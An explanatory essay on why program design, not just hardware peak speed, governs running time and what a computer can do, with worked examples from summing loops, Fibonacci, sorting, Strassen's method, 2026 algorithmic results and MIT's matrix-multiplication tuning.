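# Why software design, not only hardware speed, determines how fast a program runs and what it computes

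## What does the machine fix, and what does the program fix?

A program's running time is how long it takes to finish on a given input and machine. A faster processor shortens it by executing more steps per second. Software also affects running time, because two programs that give identical answers can need very different numbers of steps or use the same processor more or less efficiently. Still, people tend to describe a computer by one number, the operations it can perform per second, and some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from such numbers. How informative such a number is depends on which parts of a computation the machine determines and which the program determines.

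### One sum, several programs

Open Book Project's *What Is Algorithm Analysis?*, a chapter of an online programming textbook, gives three short Python programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One uses a loop that starts a running total at zero and adds each number in turn. Another does the same thing with unhelpful variable names and a needless extra step. The third has no loop and uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which works because the smallest and largest numbers add up to n + 1, as do the second smallest and second largest, and so on inwards.

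All three programs give the same output for each input, so they have the same input-output behaviour. The two loops also share an algorithm, the sequence of steps that turns input into output, while the formula is a different algorithm. Each program is a separate implementation, which is the actual code, including the language, the layout of data in memory and any use of parallel hardware.

The textbook's timings show how much can hang on the algorithm. The plain loop took about 0.0019 seconds for n = 10,000 and about 0.18 seconds for n = 1,000,000. The formula took one or two microseconds at every size up to a hundred million. At n = 1,000,000 the gap is a factor of nearly 200,000. (Treat that as rough, because a microsecond is close to the shortest interval such a timer can register.)

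The machine may not run a program the way the programmer wrote it. A compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, can change the steps as long as the answers stay the same. In *When compilers surprise you*, Matt Godbolt (2025) gave the same summing loop to two widely used compilers. GCC produced a loop that adds two numbers on each pass, while Clang replaced the loop with a rearranged version of the formula for the sum. Clang's result surprised Godbolt, who has worked with compilers for more than twenty years.

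There is no settled answer to whether GCC's two-at-a-time loop is a new algorithm or a new implementation of the old one. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (Yanofsky, 2017) treats an algorithm as a family of programs that are "essentially the same", and concedes that which programs qualify is partly subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes cases where people can reasonably disagree, and argues that the answer can depend on what the algorithm is for. Neither identical input-output behaviour nor identical code works as a test. If input-output behaviour were the test, an efficient method for finding the shortest network that links a set of points would be the same algorithm as a brute-force search for it, as a 2025 paper also titled *When are two algorithms the same?* points out. If the code had to be identical,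 renaming a variable would create a new algorithm.

This vagueness matters little for running time, because both sides of the disputed border are software. It matters more when someone credits a speed-up to "better algorithms" and leaves out the coding.

TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs, is designed so that programmers state what to compute separately from the "schedule", which sets how to carry it out. In *Introducing Instruction-Accurate Simulators for Performance Estimation of Autotuning Workloads*, Pelke, Bosbach and colleagues (2025) used TVM to generate 500 implementations for each of five versions of one neural-network operation, and timed them on real processors. All 500 implementations of a given version did the same computation. Engineers use this kind of trial and error because there are so many possible schedules, and the hardware is so complicated, that it is impractical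 to work out the fastest one on paper.

### Operations, rates and running time

An operation is one elementary step, such as an addition or a comparison. What counts as one step is a convention. Adding two 32-bit numbers is a single step to most programmers but 32 or more to an electrical engineer, as the US Naval Academy's *Big O and growth rate* notes. In scientific computing and AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part. The number of steps is given in FLOP, and the rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An older measure of speed, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), counts every kind of instruction, including those that only move data.

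The figure on a specification sheet is normally the peak rate, the highest number of operations per second that the machine can perform. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines it as the "fastest a machine can run without software or data." The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TOP500, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers since 1993, describes it as a calculation on paper. For example, an Intel Itanium 2 processor ticks 1.5 billion times a second and can complete four floating-point operations per tick, so its peak rate, which no program will exceed, is 6 billion FLOP/s.

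A machine runs below its peak rate when it runs a program on data. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the program achieves. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has a peak rate of 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a billion billion FLOP/s). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, the equation-solving test that TOP500 uses to rank supercomputers, a utilisation of about 80%. On another test, HPCG, the same machine reached 0.022 exaflop/s, or 0.8% of peak (TOP500, 2026).

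These quantities fit together in one line:

running time = W(n) / (P × u)

Here W(n) is the number of operations the program performs on an input of size n, P is the peak rate and u is utilisation. The equation is true by definition, because P × u is the rate the program actually achieves and work divided by rate is time. It therefore can't predict a running time until someone has counted or estimated W(n) and u, since a hardware figure gives only P.

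Programmers find W(n) by counting how often the most frequently repeated instruction runs. Princeton University's *Analysis of Algorithms* does this for a program that checks every possible triple among n numbers. Its most repeated instruction runs n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 times, or about 166 million times for a thousand numbers. Utilisation is harder to work out from the code alone, because it depends on how well the program suits the machine.

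A textbook exercise from the University of Minnesota Duluth provides numbers for the formula. A program needs a billion instructions on a processor that ticks two billion times a second. Half of the instructions take three ticks, 30% take four and 20% take five, so the average is 3.7 ticks and the program runs for 1.85 seconds. If every instruction took three ticks, the processor would reach its peak rate of 667 million instructions a second, or 667 MIPS. With the actual mix, it runs at about 540 MIPS, a utilisation of 81%. If a programmer finds a way to do the job with half as many instructions in the same mix, the running time falls to 0.93 seconds, but the processor's peak rate is still 667 MIPS.

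W(n) and P must use the same unit of work. The Python loop did a million additions in 0.18 seconds, or between five and six million per second. That rate is very low for a modern processor because Python executes many machine instructions for each addition in the source code. This overhead appears as low utilisation if the unit is an addition and as a large W(n) if the unit is a machine instruction, but the running time is 0.18 seconds either way.

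The same issue explains why the TOP500 supercomputer ranking forbids Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer operations than the ordinary method, although entrants may tune their software heavily. TOP500 calculates speed by dividing the standard number of operations for the problem by the time taken. An entrant who used Strassen's method could therefore finish sooner and get credit for operations that the machine never performed. The organisers have to exclude this real improvement in software so that the ranking compares hardware.

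### One machine, any program

So far the program has affected only how long an answer takes. It also settles what the machine computes in the first place.

A general-purpose computer keeps its instructions in memory, in the same form as its data. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of an instruction stored as the number 6809430217. The final 17 stands for addition, and the other digits give two positions in memory. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in position 4302. A control unit carries out instructions in order unless one sends it to another point in the list, which lets the machine repeat steps until some condition holds. A programmer can change the program by writing different numbers into memory, without changing the circuits.

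Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each computing task. One digital computer can do them all, given enough storage and a suitable program for each. He held that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, even the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have been about 100 times slower than the computer running at Manchester in Turing's day, which was itself one of the slower machines of the time.

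A machine's peak rate therefore does not depend on what the machine is used for. A machine rated at a million billion FLOP/s has the same rating whether it is playing chess, forecasting the weather or running a language model (a program that generates text). The rating would also be the same if nobody had worked out how to write a chess program, although the machine would then be unable to play chess. Nor does the rating show whether a given program fits in the machine's memory, because memory capacity is listed separately on the specification sheet.

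### How a time limit turns speed into ability

Turing set speed aside, but for many tasks it matters when the answer arrives. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is no use next week. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour from feasible behaviour. Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right output. It is feasible on a particular machine if some program running on that machine produces the right output at the right moment, a condition that far fewer behaviours meet.

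In chess, a program that follows every line of play to the end of the game will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules. No foreseeable processor will be fast enough to make up that difference. An ordinary computer can play a decent game with a different program, one that looks only a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the rest.

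Russell and Subramanian prove that when a program has a fixed, known deadline and a set of ready-made procedures, its best choice is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In their example, three procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the best available quality is 0.5. A processor that is 10% faster cuts the seven-second procedure to about 6.4 seconds, which is still too slow, so quality stays at 0.5. A processor that is 20% faster cuts it to about 5.8 seconds, and quality rises to 0.7. A programmer can get the same improvement on the old processor by removing a sixth of the procedure's steps. To someone who sees only the results, either change looks like an improvement in the machine.

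Other programs are anytime algorithms, which *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) describes as having a solution ready whenever someone stops them, except perhaps during a short initial period, and improving it with more computing time. This approach suits route planning well. A recent example is *KAYROS* (2026), a program that plans vehicle routes when travel times change over the day.

Suppose a route planner has one second to answer and performs a billion operations per second. If it measures each candidate route from scratch, using 10,000 operations, it can compare 100,000 routes. But most candidates differ from the previous one in only a few legs. A planner that recalculates just those legs, using 100 operations, can compare ten million. If it checks the same candidates in the same order and then continues, its best route will be at least as short as the slower planner's, and often shorter.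 Speed can therefore change the planner's output. A planner that stops after one second may also return a better route on a new laptop than on an old one, whereas the sum from 1 to 10,000 is 50,005,000 on any computer.

Checking more candidates does not always improve the result much, though. *Solving Orienteering with Category Constraints Using Prioritized Search* (2017) tested a planner that searches for the highest-scoring tour within a set running time. Even when that time was very short, its scores were very close to the best possible on every data set. It found good tours early and spent most of the remaining time confirming that nothing much better existed. A simple greedy program took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds and scored clearly worse. A faster processor would have added little to the planner's scores, because the planner's advantage came from its search order.

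Software can also gain time before a deadline by starting work early. *Offline Vehicle Routing Problem with Online Bookings* (2022) deals with paratransit, door-to-door transport for people who cannot easily use ordinary buses. When a passenger calls to book a trip, the system has seconds to settle on a pickup time, which is too little for existing methods to work out good routes for the whole fleet. The gap between calls is much longer, but nobody knows in advance how long it will be. The paper therefore proposes an anytime planner that starts improving the routes after each booking and stops when the next call comes in, so partly improved routes are ready for the next passenger.

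## How can two programs give the same answers at very different speeds?

Two programs that give the same output for every input can differ enormously in W(n), the number of operations they perform, often because one repeats work that the other does once.

The Fibonacci numbers are a standard example. The sequence starts with 0 and 1, and every later number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. A programmer can turn that definition directly into a recursive function, one that calls itself. To get the 50th number (counting the initial 0 as number zero), the function calls itself for the 49th and the 48th and adds the results. But computing the 49th also requires the 48th, so the program computes the 48th twice. It computes the 47th three times, the 46th five times and the 45th eight times, and makes about 41 billion calls in total. A loop that starts from 0 and 1 and keeps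 only the latest two numbers gets the same answer, 12,586,269,025, with 49 additions.

At a billion calls per second, the recursive program takes 41 seconds to compute the 50th Fibonacci number. It would take about 36,000 years to compute the 100th, which the loop computes with 99 additions. Each step along the sequence multiplies the recursive program's work by about 1.618, so a machine 1,000 times faster would get only 14 places further in the same time, to the 64th number.

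### Growth rates

The growth rate of W(n) is how fast it rises as n gets larger, ignoring constant multipliers. Computer scientists write it in "big O" notation. W(n) is O(n²) if it stays below some fixed multiple of n², however big, once n is large enough.

Sorting is a more practical example than Fibonacci numbers. Bubble sort goes through a list comparing each item with the next, swaps any pair that is in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. A million items can take about a million passes of a million comparisons each, or 10^12 in all. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. A million items take about 20 rounds of halving, and merging takes at most about a million comparisons per round, or 2×10^7 in all. In general, the number of comparisons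 for n items grows as n² for bubble sort and n log n for merge sort.

Suppose an old machine makes 10 million comparisons per second and a new one makes 10 billion. The old machine sorts a million items with merge sort in two seconds, while the new one needs 100 seconds to sort them with bubble sort. The new machine is 1,000 times faster but takes 50 times as long. With ten million items, it would take about 430 times as long.

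The growth rate also determines how much a faster machine is worth to its owner:

| Operation count | Example | Input a machine 1,000 times faster handles in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| n | adding up a list | 1,000 times larger |
| n log n | merge sort | about 680 times larger, starting from a million items |
| n² | bubble sort | about 32 times larger |
| n³ | ordinary matrix multiplication | 10 times larger |
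| 1.618^n | recursive Fibonacci | 14 places further |

### Strassen's method and its crossover size

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. Cutting each matrix into four blocks and building the result from eight products of blocks takes the same number of multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven block products, though it uses 18 additions and subtractions of blocks.

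Using seven block products instead of eight saves only an eighth of the multiplications. But each block product is itself a matrix multiplication, so the program can apply the same method inside it, and the savings compound. Two levels take 49 products, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten levels reduce the blocks to single numbers, and the count falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million. Each doubling of n multiplies the number of products by seven, and since 2 to the power of 2.81 is about 7, W(n) grows as n^2.81 rather than n³.

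On small matrices, the extra additions in Strassen's method take more work than the product it avoids. The ordinary method takes 2n³ − n² additions and multiplications in total, while one level of Strassen's takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n². These counts are equal at n = 15, so Strassen's method takes fewer operations only above that size. The input size at which a program with a better growth rate starts to outperform another is called the crossover size.

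Crossover sizes on real machines can be much larger, because some operations take longer than others. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports timings for matrices of whole numbers. When both methods ran in plain Python on a Windows machine, Strassen's took 184 seconds at n = 512 and the ordinary method took 124. At n = 4,096, Strassen's was faster, taking about 17.6 hours compared with 19.2. NumPy, a widely used library of compiled code, took less than 13 minutes for the same job. The paper estimates that the plain Python version of Strassen's method would not catch up with NumPy until n reached about 10^16, and no computer could store a matrix that large.

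A hybrid that used Strassen's method to split the matrices into blocks of size 128, and NumPy to multiply the blocks, worked far better and finished the 4,096 case in 35 seconds. Most of that gain came from giving NumPy blocks of a size it handles well, which is a matter of implementation. Strassen's method needs seven products instead of eight at each halving, so the five halvings from 4,096 to 128 cut the multiplications by only about half. In the same experiments, a program that split the matrices but kept all eight products took almost twice as long as the hybrid but still beat NumPy comfortably. For matrices with decimal entries, the hybrid had no apparent advantage over NumPy.

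### Trading memory for time

A program can avoid repeating work by storing results. If the recursive Fibonacci function stores each number it computes and checks for a stored result before computing another, it needs only 49 additions, like the loop. A programmer can also store the answers in advance in a lookup table. Only 94 Fibonacci numbers are small enough to fit in 64 binary digits (bits), the usual size of a whole number on a modern computer. A table of all 94 takes 752 bytes, and a program can look up any of them with one read from memory.

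Most tasks have too many possible inputs for a program to store every answer in advance. For example, a simple program for counting the 1s in a 64-bit number checks the bits one at a time. A faster program stores the answer for each of the 256 possible 8-bit pieces, looks up the eight pieces of the input and adds the results. With a table of 65,536 entries, it can use 16-bit pieces and needs only four lookups. But each extra bit doubles the size of the table, so a table covering every 64-bit input would need about 1.8×10^19 entries. At one byte each, they would fill 18 million terabytes, and a machine writing a billion entries per second would take 585 years to fill them in.

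Tables for small pieces of a problem are often a useful compromise, as a recent advance in map colouring shows. Four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, but finding such a colouring quickly is hard. Until this year, the best method took a number of steps proportional to n² for a map of n regions. It found one place where it could simplify the map, removed a few regions and started again, so it needed about n rounds of about n steps. Thorup (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, proved that every map has many such places. A program can therefore shrink the map by a constant fraction in each round, which reduces the total number of steps to n log n. In November, an international team reduced it further, to a fixed multiple of n. According to Daily Baltic's *Researchers find fastest way to color any planar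 map* (2026), their method divides the map into small sections and prepares tables of the possible colour combinations for each, so it does not have to recalculate long chains of colour changes.

### How anyone knows that the answers are the same

Two programs behave identically only if they give the same answer for every possible input, and people usually check only some inputs. The NumPy experiment compared the Strassen hybrid with NumPy on more than a million multiplications of matrices with various sizes and random values, and the answers always matched.

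Matching results on random tests are good evidence that two programs give the same answers, but the programs can still disagree on many inputs. Suppose two programs each take one 64-bit number and disagree on three inputs in every million. A million random tests would miss the disagreement about 5% of the time, even though the programs would give different answers on some 55 trillion inputs. Errors also tend to cluster in special cases that random tests rarely hit.

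For decimals, "the same answer" has to mean "nearly the same", because computers round after each operation and the order of operations can affect the last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Strassen's method adds numbers in a different order from the ordinary method, so their results for decimal matrices can differ slightly, and someone has to decide how much difference to accept.

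No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same output for the same input. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program Q and write two more. Program A receives a number n, runs Q for n steps, and outputs 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Program B always outputs 0. A and B have the same input-output behaviour exactly when Q never stops, so a tool that could compare any two programs could also determine whether any given Q stops. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Testing may not reveal a difference either. If Q stops after 10^30 steps, A and B differ only when n is at least 10^30, and A would take too long to run on such inputs for anyone to see the difference.

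Undecidability rules out a universal method, but people can still prove that particular programs give the same answers. Multiplying out Strassen's seven products confirms that they give the right four blocks, and the formula for the sum from 1 to n has a one-line proof. Both proofs rely on examining how the programs work, because their outputs alone would not have been enough.

### Is there always a faster program?

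Outputs show even less about how much work a task needs. A program that makes 41 billion calls and one that does 49 additions can both output 12,586,269,025, and no list of outputs can rule out an even faster program.

Some functions have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, in what is now called the speed-up theorem. For any speed-up, however large, such as from t steps to the logarithm of t, there is a function with only 0 and 1 as outputs that can always be computed faster. Given any program for the function, another program achieves that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs, and it can be improved on in the same way, without end. The exception for finitely many inputs is necessary because any program can include a lookup table for a few of them. In 1971 Blum added that no general procedure can turn a program for a function into a significantly faster one in this sense.

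Blum constructed his functions for the proof, but some everyday tasks have a lower bound, a proved minimum number of operations. The simplest bounds come from having to read the input. To add up a million arbitrary numbers, for example, a program has to read all of them. The formula n(n + 1)/2 avoids this only because the numbers from 1 to n follow a pattern. The new map-colouring method has the best possible growth rate because any program must look at every region at least once.

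There is a limit to how few comparisons a program can use to sort a list. A list of n different items can start out in n! (n factorial) orders, and the program has to tell them apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. For a million items, that means at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 18.95 million, so no comparison sort can improve on its worst case by more than about 2.5% for a list this size.

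A lower bound applies only to programs that work the way its proof assumes. A program sorting a million exam marks between 0 and 100, for example, doesn't need to compare them with each other. It can count how many candidates got each mark and then write the marks out in order, which takes a few million simple steps.

*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog run by two theorists, describes recent results on how many operations it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. In August 2026 Google DeepMind lowered the exponent of n in the operation count to 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, thought 2.25 might be the limit but never expected a proof. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications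 or divisions. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices that is 2.8 million, against a billion multiplications for the ordinary method, so a programmer using such methods can cut the multiplications by a factor of at most about 360. Nobody has proved such a limit for programs that work directly on the binary digits of the numbers.

Many other supposed limits were only assumptions. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that every program for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to derive limits for many other problems, such as finding a large group of network members who are all linked to each other. *The Exponential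 Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Limits that rested on the hypothesis alone lost their support, although some may still be true.

No one yet knows whether satisfiability has a polynomial algorithm, one whose operation count stays below some fixed power of n. This is the P versus NP question. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he is 96% confident that no such algorithm exists.

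### The algorithms of November 2026

Two long-standing questions about growth rates fell in the same week of November 2026, both with AI doing most of the work.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method sorts the links by length and accepts them in order, skipping any that would close a loop. With m links, the sorting takes about m log m comparisons. In 1995, a method that makes random choices reached linear time, a fixed multiple of m. By 2000, the best method without random choices took time proportional to m times α, where α grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network a computer could store. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) reached linear time without random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson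 quotes, they wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check the argument and make it simpler and clearer.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that its growth rate was the best possible, but they could not determine what that rate was. The new proof implies that their algorithm has always run in linear time, although nobody knew this for the first 24 years.

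A linear-time method can still be slow if the fixed multiple is large. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the maximum number of cost comparisons that different methods need. The first explicit figure for the linear method, from a preprint, was 944 per link. Kruskal's method with merge sort needs at most about 19 per link for a network of a million links, and this figure rises by only one each time the number of links doubles. The bound of 944 is therefore lower than Kruskal's only for networks with more than about 3×10^284 links.

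Zadeh, who used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments, reduced the 944 to less than 5.824. That guarantee is better than Kruskal's from about 108 links upwards. But if the million links join only 2,001 points, a method from 2012 has a better guarantee of at most about 3.03 comparisons per link, even though its growth rate is worse in general. Zadeh also proved that, on some networks, every method needs more than 1.641 comparisons per link, so future algorithms can improve on the worst-case figure of 5.824 by a factor of at most 3.55.

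These figures include only comparisons between the costs of two links. Zadeh does not count any other computation, including exhaustive searches that would take impractically long on a real machine. A program could make very few comparisons and still run far slower than Kruskal's.

The other question concerned linear programming, which means choosing the best values for a set of quantities within limits. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with the labour and materials it has. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, mathematicians have known how to solve such problems in polynomial time. However, Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this guarantee depends on how many bits it takes to write down the numbers in the problem. If a price has more digits, each arithmetic step takes longer, and the method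 may also need more steps. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the maximum number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released the first one for linear programming on 24 November.

The practical benefit is less obvious. Software that stores every number in 64 bits already limits the number of digits, so longer numbers can't make the step count grow indefinitely. A proof that the step count is polynomial also gives little indication of how it compares with the step counts of existing solvers on ordinary problems.

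### When a better growth rate does not help

Some improvements are too small to notice. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and for a signal of n samples, the running time of the fastest known algorithm long grew as n log n. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 replaced log n with log n to the power of 0.9999999999999. For a billion samples, that saves less than one operation in a trillion, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Aaronson (2026) did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. Within days, others had lowered the power to about 0.999, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. That saves about a third of one percent on the same billion samples.

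The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Methods better than checking every triple take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and theorists had conjectured for half a century that this was essentially the best possible. In October, a result that used a key idea from an Anthropic model lowered the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would make the program about 1% faster than an n² method if the constant multipliers on the step counts were equal. By 11 October, Big O Speedrun listed an exponent of 1.962, which would make the program about 1.7 times as fast on the same assumption, but a constant multiplier twice as large would cancel that gain.

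The new satisfiability algorithm, which overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is the extreme case. Theorists call such methods "galactic" because they would be faster only on inputs too large to fit in the universe. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT how the algorithm works and learned that it tries every setting of the variables whenever there are fewer than 10^(10^25) of them. The universe has only around 10^80 atoms, so the algorithm does exactly what the oldest, slow method does on every input that could exist.

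A method with a poor growth rate in the worst case can still work well in practice. The simplex method for linear programming treats the permitted combinations of quantities as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner. In November OpenAI proved that on some solids even the shortest route between two corners has more steps than any polynomial bound allows, so a version of the method that visits only exact corners can't run in polynomial time in the worst case. But Huiberts, who got the figure from an AI, reports that the smallest such solid in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, one for each quantity in the problem. Practical simplex programs also take shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover, such as shifting the problem's limits slightly before starting. Huiberts and co-authors had already proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time.

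## How much of its rated speed does a machine deliver?

A better algorithm lowers the operation count, W(n). A programmer can also speed up a program without changing W(n) by raising utilisation, the share of the machine's peak rate that the program achieves. In a teaching example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the same arithmetic on the same machine takes from nearly six hours down to 0.4 seconds, depending on how the program is written.

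### From six hours to 0.4 seconds

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method. Every version of the program performs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, additions and multiplications. The server has 18 cores, each of which can run its own sequence of instructions. A core ticks 2.9 billion times a second and can complete 16 floating-point operations per tick, so the server's peak rate is about 836 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). At that rate the job would take 0.16 seconds.

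| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler told to optimise | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices cut into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 | 9.2% |
| Repeated splitting | 1.30 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
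| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

Python is slow here because it uses an interpreter, a program that reads, decodes and carries out one statement at a time. The innermost statement runs 69 billion times. Each run takes about 306 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or nearly 900 clock ticks, to do one multiplication and one addition. Java also starts with an interpreter, but it translates code that runs often into machine instructions. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

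The first C version still needs about 49 ticks per step, mostly because it waits for data. The server takes about 50 nanoseconds to fetch a number from main memory, and a core could do more than 2,000 operations in that time. To shorten these waits, processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories close to the cores. The nearest cache delivers data in about two nanoseconds.

Data moves between memory and cache in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight of these numbers. The matrices are stored row by row, but the first C program reads one of them column by column. It fetches eight numbers to use one, and the cache has often discarded the other seven before the program needs them. Swapping the two inner loops makes the program read along the rows. In a simulation, this reduced the share of memory accesses that missed the last-level cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. The three loops can be nested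 in six orders, all correct, with running times from 178 to 3,057 seconds.

Cutting the matrices into tiles also reduces memory traffic. The simple loops make about 16.8 million memory accesses to compute one row of the result. A 64 × 64 tile of the result has as many entries as a row, but the program can compute it with about 528,000 accesses because it reuses each number it fetches. Leiserson chose the tile size by experiment. The program took 6.74 seconds with tiles of size 4, 1.74 seconds with size 32 and 2.13 seconds with size 128.

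The next version keeps splitting the matrices into quarters, which gives it suitable tiles for every level of cache. It computes eight block products at each split, rather than Strassen's seven, so the operation count stays the same. When it split the matrices down to single numbers, it took 94 seconds because it spent most of its time making function calls. Stopping at blocks of size 32 cut this to 1.30 seconds.

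The last two versions use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers limit their use because many machines lack the newest ones. Leiserson first told the compiler which instructions the server had, then wrote the key parts by hand and rearranged the data to suit the vector instructions.

No single step made the program more than 18 times faster, but together the steps made it about 53,000 times faster. Using 18 cores accounts for a factor of 18, and the remaining factor of nearly 3,000 came from using each core better.

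*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, reports a version of the experiment in which the Python program took about seven hours and the final one about 0.4 seconds. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the overall speedup as a factor of 62,806 and the gain from moving from Python to C as a factor of 47, compared with 18 in the lecture. The total speedup is therefore more reliable than the share credited to any one step.

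### How typical is this?

Leiserson warns students not to expect gains this large from most programs. Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to speed up because it uses each number thousands of times and its steps are regular and largely independent. The Python program is also an artificially bad starting point, because few people who need large matrix products write the loops in Python.

Python programmers usually multiply matrices by calling a library such as NumPy. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reports times for 1,500 × 1,500 matrices on an old laptop: 513 seconds for loops in standard Python, 2.2 seconds for simple C and 0.17 seconds for NumPy. A Python programmer who calls NumPy gets a faster program than a C programmer who writes the obvious loops, because someone else has already tuned the library's code.

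Much software goes untuned partly because tuning has drawbacks. *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) also multiplies matrices of size 4,096, and calls almost 50% of peak an excellent result. But it finds that code becomes harder to maintain and to move to other machines as it gets closer to the peak rate. Programmers also save time by adapting general-purpose software to narrower jobs, but the efficiency losses compound when such software is layered. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of twenty layers, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution, which together are about 1% as efficient as they could be.

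A well-tuned program can also use a smaller share of peak speed when it moves to a new machine. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, moved the MIT example to a server with a peak rate of 4,608 billion FLOP/s, 5.5 times that of the old one. The repeated-splitting version's running time fell only from 1.30 to 1.09 seconds, and its utilisation fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. The new server had more cores and wider vector instructions, and the program made little use of either. After engineers rewrote the innermost part by hand, the program ran in 0.052 seconds, at 57.7% of peak.

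Schardl also describes a second handwritten version that executed slightly fewer instructions than the first and read from the nearest cache half as often, but was slower, taking 0.063 seconds. It relied on instructions that rearrange numbers within a vector. On that processor, only one part of each core can execute them, and that part also does arithmetic, so it became a bottleneck. The engineers had exact counts of instructions and memory reads, but still had to run both programs to find out which was faster.

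### Serial work and communication

The MIT program ran almost 18 times faster on 18 cores, which is rare. Most programs have some serial work, steps that have to happen one after another. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If N processors can share a fraction p of the original running time, the program can speed up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

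Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 95 of those seconds are spent on work that multiple cores can share. On 18 cores, the shared work takes 5.3 seconds and the rest still takes 5, so the program runs 9.7 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores, it couldn't run more than 20 times as fast. *CLEAR*, a paper proposing a new measure of progress in computing, cites this limit as one reason counting transistors no longer tracks performance well.

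Under this law, serial work limits the speed-up more as processors are added. A speed-up of 17.97 on 18 cores implies that only about 0.01% of the MIT program's work was serial. On 16,384 processors, the same share of serial work would limit the speed-up to about 6,200.

Amdahl's formula also leaves out the time spent coordinating the cores. Leiserson's program divides the outermost loop among the cores, so each core gets one large piece of work. When the program divided the innermost loop instead, it handed out work and collected results about 16.8 million times. It took 532 seconds on 18 cores, nearly ten times as long as on one core.

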